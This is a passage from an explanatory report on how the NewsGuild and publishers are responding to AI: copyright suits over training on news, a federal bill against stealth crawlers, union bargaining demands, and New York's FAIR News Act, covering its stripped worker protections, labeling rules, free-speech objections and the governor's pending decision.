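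It also depends on publishers having something to sell. If training is fair use, developers don't need to pay for a license to train on articles they have lawfully obtained. Publishers could still charge for access to private archives or a feed of new stories, but they would have less bargaining power.

### The lawsuits and the bot bill

Courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Federal judges in California found that it was in *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). In Manhattan, where the New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, Judge Sidney Stein had not ruled as of mid-November 2026.

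The federal government has sided with the developers in that case. The Justice Department warned in a September filing that misreading fair use would hold back creative and scientific progress (United States, 2026).

The NewsGuild has moved closer to the publishers' position. On October 30, 2026, it joined Rebuild Local News and other groups in a friend-of-the-court brief on AI scraping, which argued that AI companies' unpaid use of news threatens community journalism (Rebuild Local News, *Local News Publishers, Unions and Advocacy Groups File Amicus Brief*, 2026). The brief almost certainly concerns the Manhattan litigation against OpenAI, since such briefs were due in that case the same day (Albanese, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*, 2026).

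In his 2023 comments, Schleuss had stayed out of the dispute between publishers and developers. One of the union's partners in the brief was Local Independent Online News Publishers, a group Jarvis had praised as a home of innovation, so the complaint about unpaid use doesn't come only from the old chains.

Of the earlier opponents, the News/Media Alliance backed the publishers and Public Knowledge backed OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the musicians' union and the two Writers Guilds filed their own brief. Phillips, in *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case*, quotes them as saying that unlicensed training also harms "the countless professionals behind the work." Schleuss made a similar point in 2023. But a ruling for the publishers would strengthen the rights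 of copyright owners, and employers own the copyright in staff journalism.

Publishers are also trying to find out who is copying them. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act. The bill would require web crawlers to identify themselves and disclose their purpose, according to *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* (Ripon Advance, 2026). It would also ban bots that disguise themselves or pose as human users in connection with generative AI services. Fines could reach $53,000 per violation, according to *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress* (Stan, 2026).

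The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, wrote the AI bot transparency bill, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*. In Rep. Laurel Lee's announcement of the bill, the alliance called basic disclosure "the first step" toward a healthy marketplace. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version in November, and 131 organizations signed a letter of support, as Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* reported.

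The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. In *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, its staff members Daly and Noble (2026) argued that the bill would miss harmful bots and hurt everyone else, since people also depend on crawlers to search and archive the web.

If the bill works as its sponsors intend, publishers will be able to see which AI companies visit their sites and ask them to pay. Reporters would still have to negotiate with their publishers for a share.

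## What rules does the union want for AI in newsrooms?

The NewsGuild wants people to produce what newsrooms publish, and it wants employers to negotiate before they adopt AI tools. Schleuss put both demands to the Senate in 2023, and the union has since pressed for AI rules in contract talks and in a national campaign called "News, Not Slop." In 2026 it also backed a New York bill, the FAIR News Act, which originally included much of what the union was asking for. The legislature passed the bill that June after removing its protections for workers, leaving only a requirement to label news that AI has substantially created. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31, 2026, to sign or veto it.

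### Who should write the news

In his 2023 comments, Schleuss wrote that "all publishable content should be produced by a human." He argued that ethical journalists explain how they got their facts, while many AI tools don't show what they were trained on or how they reach an answer.

He did not object to AI in general. He wrote that many members found it a helpful tool and that journalists had used it for years to analyze data and gather news. Under his rule, a reporter could use software to search thousands of court records but not to write the story about them.

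His main examples of bad practice came from Gannett. In August 2023, Gannett's Columbus Dispatch in Ohio stopped using AI to report on local sports after heavy criticism on social media. Gannett would not say whether its newsrooms had checked the reports before publishing them. That fall, journalists at Reviewed, Gannett's product review site, complained about reviews that seemed to be written by AI and had bylines of people who did not appear to exist. Some covered dietary supplements, which the site's policy ruled out. The Dispatch case is stronger evidence because the journalists at Reviewed only suspected that AI was involved.

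The union also surveyed its members in September 2023. Schleuss told the senators that members did not trust their employers to use AI responsibly or ethically. He did not say how many people answered or what share held that view, so the finding gives little idea of how widespread the distrust was.

The Associated Press already had a rule close to the one the union wanted. It told staff not to use generative AI to create publishable content and to treat its output as unvetted source material. Schleuss called these good standards but complained that the AP refused to write them into a collective bargaining agreement. Employers can usually rewrite their own policies, but a union can take a breach of contract to an arbitrator.

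Schleuss repeated this complaint in an interview for the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), saying that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines "at will." He also said that generative AI had helped him organize data and build interactive stories. Readers see interactive stories, so he seems to accept more AI in finished work than his 2023 rule allowed, but he still doubted that the tools could meet journalistic standards on their own.

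### Bargaining before the software arrives

Schleuss argued that employers already had to bargain over whether and how AI could do work that union members would otherwise do. He wanted the NLRB to state this in guidance covering both the decision to adopt AI and its effects on staff.

Suppose a newspaper wants software to write the high school sports reports that two journalists now write. If the newspaper has to bargain only over effects, it can decide on its own to use the software, then negotiate severance or new assignments for them. If it has to bargain over the decision, the union can first propose that the software only compile scores, or that an editor check every report. The union would gain time and influence, but the newspaper could still go ahead if good-faith talks reached a deadlock.

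A union can also give up its right to negotiate over AI by signing a contract that waives it. Schleuss said Gannett and other employers were demanding broad waivers that would let them introduce AI without negotiating. New guidance would do little for journalists whose contract already contained such a waiver.

Schleuss also wanted to build on employers' duty to bargain over bylines. In those talks, the union could seek public labels on AI content, advance notice when AI had altered a member's story, and the right for journalists to take their names off such stories. He thought the same legal reasoning should cover voices and images. A podcast host could then bargain for the right to refuse AI-generated narration in the host's own voice.

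A union has to know what software an employer has bought before it can negotiate about it. Schleuss said unions could already ask which vendors supplied the tools, which managers introduced them and what employee data the vendors received. They could also ask about hiring software if they had good reason to suspect discrimination. But an employer usually has no details of the data used to train the software, so workers may have to wait for biased results before they can challenge it. He added that employers often resisted even the requests the law allowed, and he wanted policymakers to do more to enforce them.

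The comments also covered confidential sources. A reporter who uses AI to transcribe an interview may not know whether the transcript is safe from hackers or will become part of a language model. Schleuss wanted a clear security standard for employers, including data minimization, which is collecting and keeping only the data a task needs.

### The "News, Not Slop" campaign

The national union launched its "News, Not Slop" campaign on December 1, 2025, around its Demands for Ethical AI in Journalism ("slop" is slang for low-quality AI content). According to NewsGuild-CWA's *Standing Up to Protect Journalism from AI Slop* (2025), the first week included a petition for readers and a rally against Business Insider's use of AI to create content. Members at Reuters planned to hand out flyers because the company had refused to agree to strong AI language in their contract. The union had a recent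 example of a contract working as intended, having just won an arbitration case against Politico for introducing AI tools without following negotiated safeguards.

The campaign's demands include transparency, job protections and a "human in the loop," according to a May 2026 post by the CWA. A "human in the loop" usually means that a person checks what the software produces. This is looser than the rule Schleuss proposed in 2023, because AI could still write the first draft.

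### What the New York bill lost

The CWA said in its post that the FAIR News Act matched those demands, which was true at the time. Senator Patricia Fahy had introduced the bill in July 2025, and Assemblymember Nily Rozic introduced the Assembly version that August. The table compares the original text published by the New York State Senate with the version that passed, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025).

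| Subject | 2025 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Label on content that generative AI substantially created, unless it is eligible for copyright | Same |
| Staff | Employers must tell workers when and how they use generative AI to create content | None |
| Human review | A worker with power to reject or change AI content must review it before publication | None |
| Training | No training of AI on journalists' work without notice, consent and a chance to bargain over pay | None |
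| Jobs | AI may not lead to layoffs, cuts in hours or pay, or the transfer of existing duties | None |
| Sources | Employers must protect confidential material that AI could access | None |
| Enforcement | None | Attorney general may seek fines and injunctions |

The training section would have given journalists more than Schleuss had asked for in 2023. A paper that wanted to license its staff's work to an AI developer would have needed their consent and could not have punished anyone for refusing. The jobs section was stricter still and, read literally, would have stopped a publisher from assigning sports reports to software even if the reporters kept their jobs and pay.

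On May 6, 2026, the unions held a press conference at the State Capitol in support of the bill. Writers Guild of America East's *WGAE, SAG-AFTRA, DGA & NewsGuild Rally Albany* (2026) still listed human review, disclosure to staff and protection of sources among the bill's terms. The amended text from the New York State Senate shows that Fahy's bill had lost all three by May 28, along with the sections on training and jobs. According to FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act*, an amendment on June 1 added the enforcement section, and the bill passed the Senate on June 4 and the Assembly on June 5. Whittaker's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* reported votes of 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly.

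The changes came so late that some coverage missed them. *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* (Manfredi, 2026) described the act as including safeguards that lawmakers had already removed.

The sponsors did not explain the cuts when they announced the bill's passage, but they called the result "legally sound" in the New York State Assembly's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News*, which suggests that legal risk was one reason. Federal law leaves states little room to regulate bargaining between private employers and unions, so the section on training would probably have been challenged in court.

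The New York local appears to have led the union's work on the bill. It was the only part of the NewsGuild listed as an endorser when the New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (2026) announced the bill in February. By the May event, the national union and the CWA's regional district had also endorsed it. After the vote, DeCarava, the local's president, called the bill "an important first step in our push for News Not Slop" in a statement from the NewsGuild of New York (2026). That description is fair, since the bill had lost most of what the union wanted from it.

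### Which stories would need a label

The final text applies to news media content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. The label must appear conspicuously at the top of a page, image or video, and audio must begin with a spoken notice. News media includes any publication or program with news, weather, traffic, sports or entertainment, including newsletters and podcasts. Publishers in other states would also have to comply if people in New York could access their content.

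If a local site gives a chatbot the statistics from a basketball game and publishes the 300-word report unchanged, the story needs a label because software wrote it and no person contributed enough to hold a copyright in it. A reporter who attends a city council meeting, uses AI to transcribe the recording and writes the story herself does not need to label it. AI did not substantially write her story, and its eligibility for copyright would exempt it anyway.

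Stories that mix human and AI writing are harder to classify. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that such a work may be eligible for copyright, but authors can claim only their own contributions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*. If an editor adds four paragraphs of original reporting to ten paragraphs from a chatbot, the publisher could try to register the story and disclaim the chatbot's paragraphs. The New York bill does not specify whether such a story counts as eligible for copyright. If the story counts, it needs no label even though software wrote most of it, and publishers could easily get around the law.

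In 2023 the Copyright Office refused to protect the AI-generated illustrations in a graphic novel, although the human-written text could qualify. A newspaper might therefore have to label an AI illustration but not the article beside it.

After giving five days' notice, the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction without having to prove that the missing label had harmed anyone. The court could also impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offense and $5,000 for each later one.

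### The objections

Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the bill would force news organizations to adopt "the government's preferred messaging." He said the state has more freedom to require disclosures in advertising because commercial speech has less protection than editorial speech. He thought singling out one technology for a label would make newsrooms take a side in a public controversy.

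*A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), from the think tank R Street Institute, made a related argument. It cited *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, a 1974 Supreme Court decision that struck down a Florida law requiring newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticized. A label is a much smaller intrusion, since it only describes how a publisher made a story. But opponents could cite the bill's findings, which declare that the state has a strong interest in "the preservation of human news work." A court could conclude from this that lawmakers wanted to discourage AI rather than inform readers.

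Critics also distrust the enforcement powers. Rottman warned that a court could halt publication and that officials might use the law to censor their critics. Senator George Borrello, a Republican who voted no, also worried about politically motivated cases, Whittaker reported. The concern about halting publication may be overstated, because a publisher could normally satisfy an injunction by adding the label. Political misuse is a more serious concern, because an attorney general could use subpoenas to investigate how a hostile newsroom produced a story, even if no penalty followed.

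Publishers would also have to guess what "substantially" means. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, asked in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative article whether a newsroom could use AI to polish grammar but not to do research. Fahy said on the Senate floor that the law would not cover spell check or articles eligible for copyright. Newsrooms would still have to apply copyright law to decide harder cases.

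R Street argued that small outlets would suffer most. National companies could pay for compliance staff, while local ones would label everything to be safe or give up AI. It cited a 2023 survey in which roughly 70% of journalists said their organizations used generative AI for tasks such as transcribing interviews, drafting headlines and translating. Most of those tasks would not trigger a label when a reporter writes the story, though translation is less clear. Labeling everything might also make stories harder to license, because a label implies that the publisher has no copyright in the story.

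Still, the bill makes no exception for small publishers. If a court treated 20 unlabeled sports reports as separate offenses, the penalties could reach $96,000. That would be a minor expense for Gannett but might close a one-person newsletter.

Supporters answered mainly that readers deserve to know. Fahy told senators that soon after she introduced the bill, a website with no named directors published an apparently AI-generated story saying the bill had already passed. Labels might help in such cases, but anonymous sites are also the least likely to obey the law and the hardest to fine. Her announcements cited a poll in which more than 76% of Americans were concerned about AI stealing or reproducing journalism, which labels would not prevent.

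Schleuss said the law would hold newsrooms to their own AI guidelines. But under the final text, a newsroom whose guidelines forbid AI-written stories could still publish one if it added the label.

Rottman preferred to leave AI rules to union contracts and to keep states from interfering with bargaining. The NewsGuild also wants AI rules in union contracts, but the New York bill would cover newsrooms without a union too.

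### The governor's decision

Hochul does not appear to have signed or vetoed the FAIR News Act as of early December 2026. It was among 388 bills awaiting her decision on November 4, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). NYPIRG, a public interest group, urged her to approve it. If she does, the law will take effect 60 days later.

On November 20, Hochul vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required generative AI services to warn users that answers might be inaccurate. She objected that it would have covered artistic work not meant to be factual and might violate free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill.

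The veto is a bad sign for the NewsGuild, but not decisive. The FAIR News Act is narrower than the vetoed bill because it covers news media rather than every generative AI system. But its definition of news media includes "entertainment reports or programming," so it could raise the same problem with artistic work. Unlike the vetoed bill, it would also regulate the press directly.

Hochul signed a law in December 2025 that requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers. Schleuss found that encouraging, and Whittaker predicted in June that Hochul would sign the news bill too. She could also approve it on condition that lawmakers amend it next year. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) includes at least five such deals among the 61 bills she had just decided. An amendment could define "substantially" or exempt small publishers.
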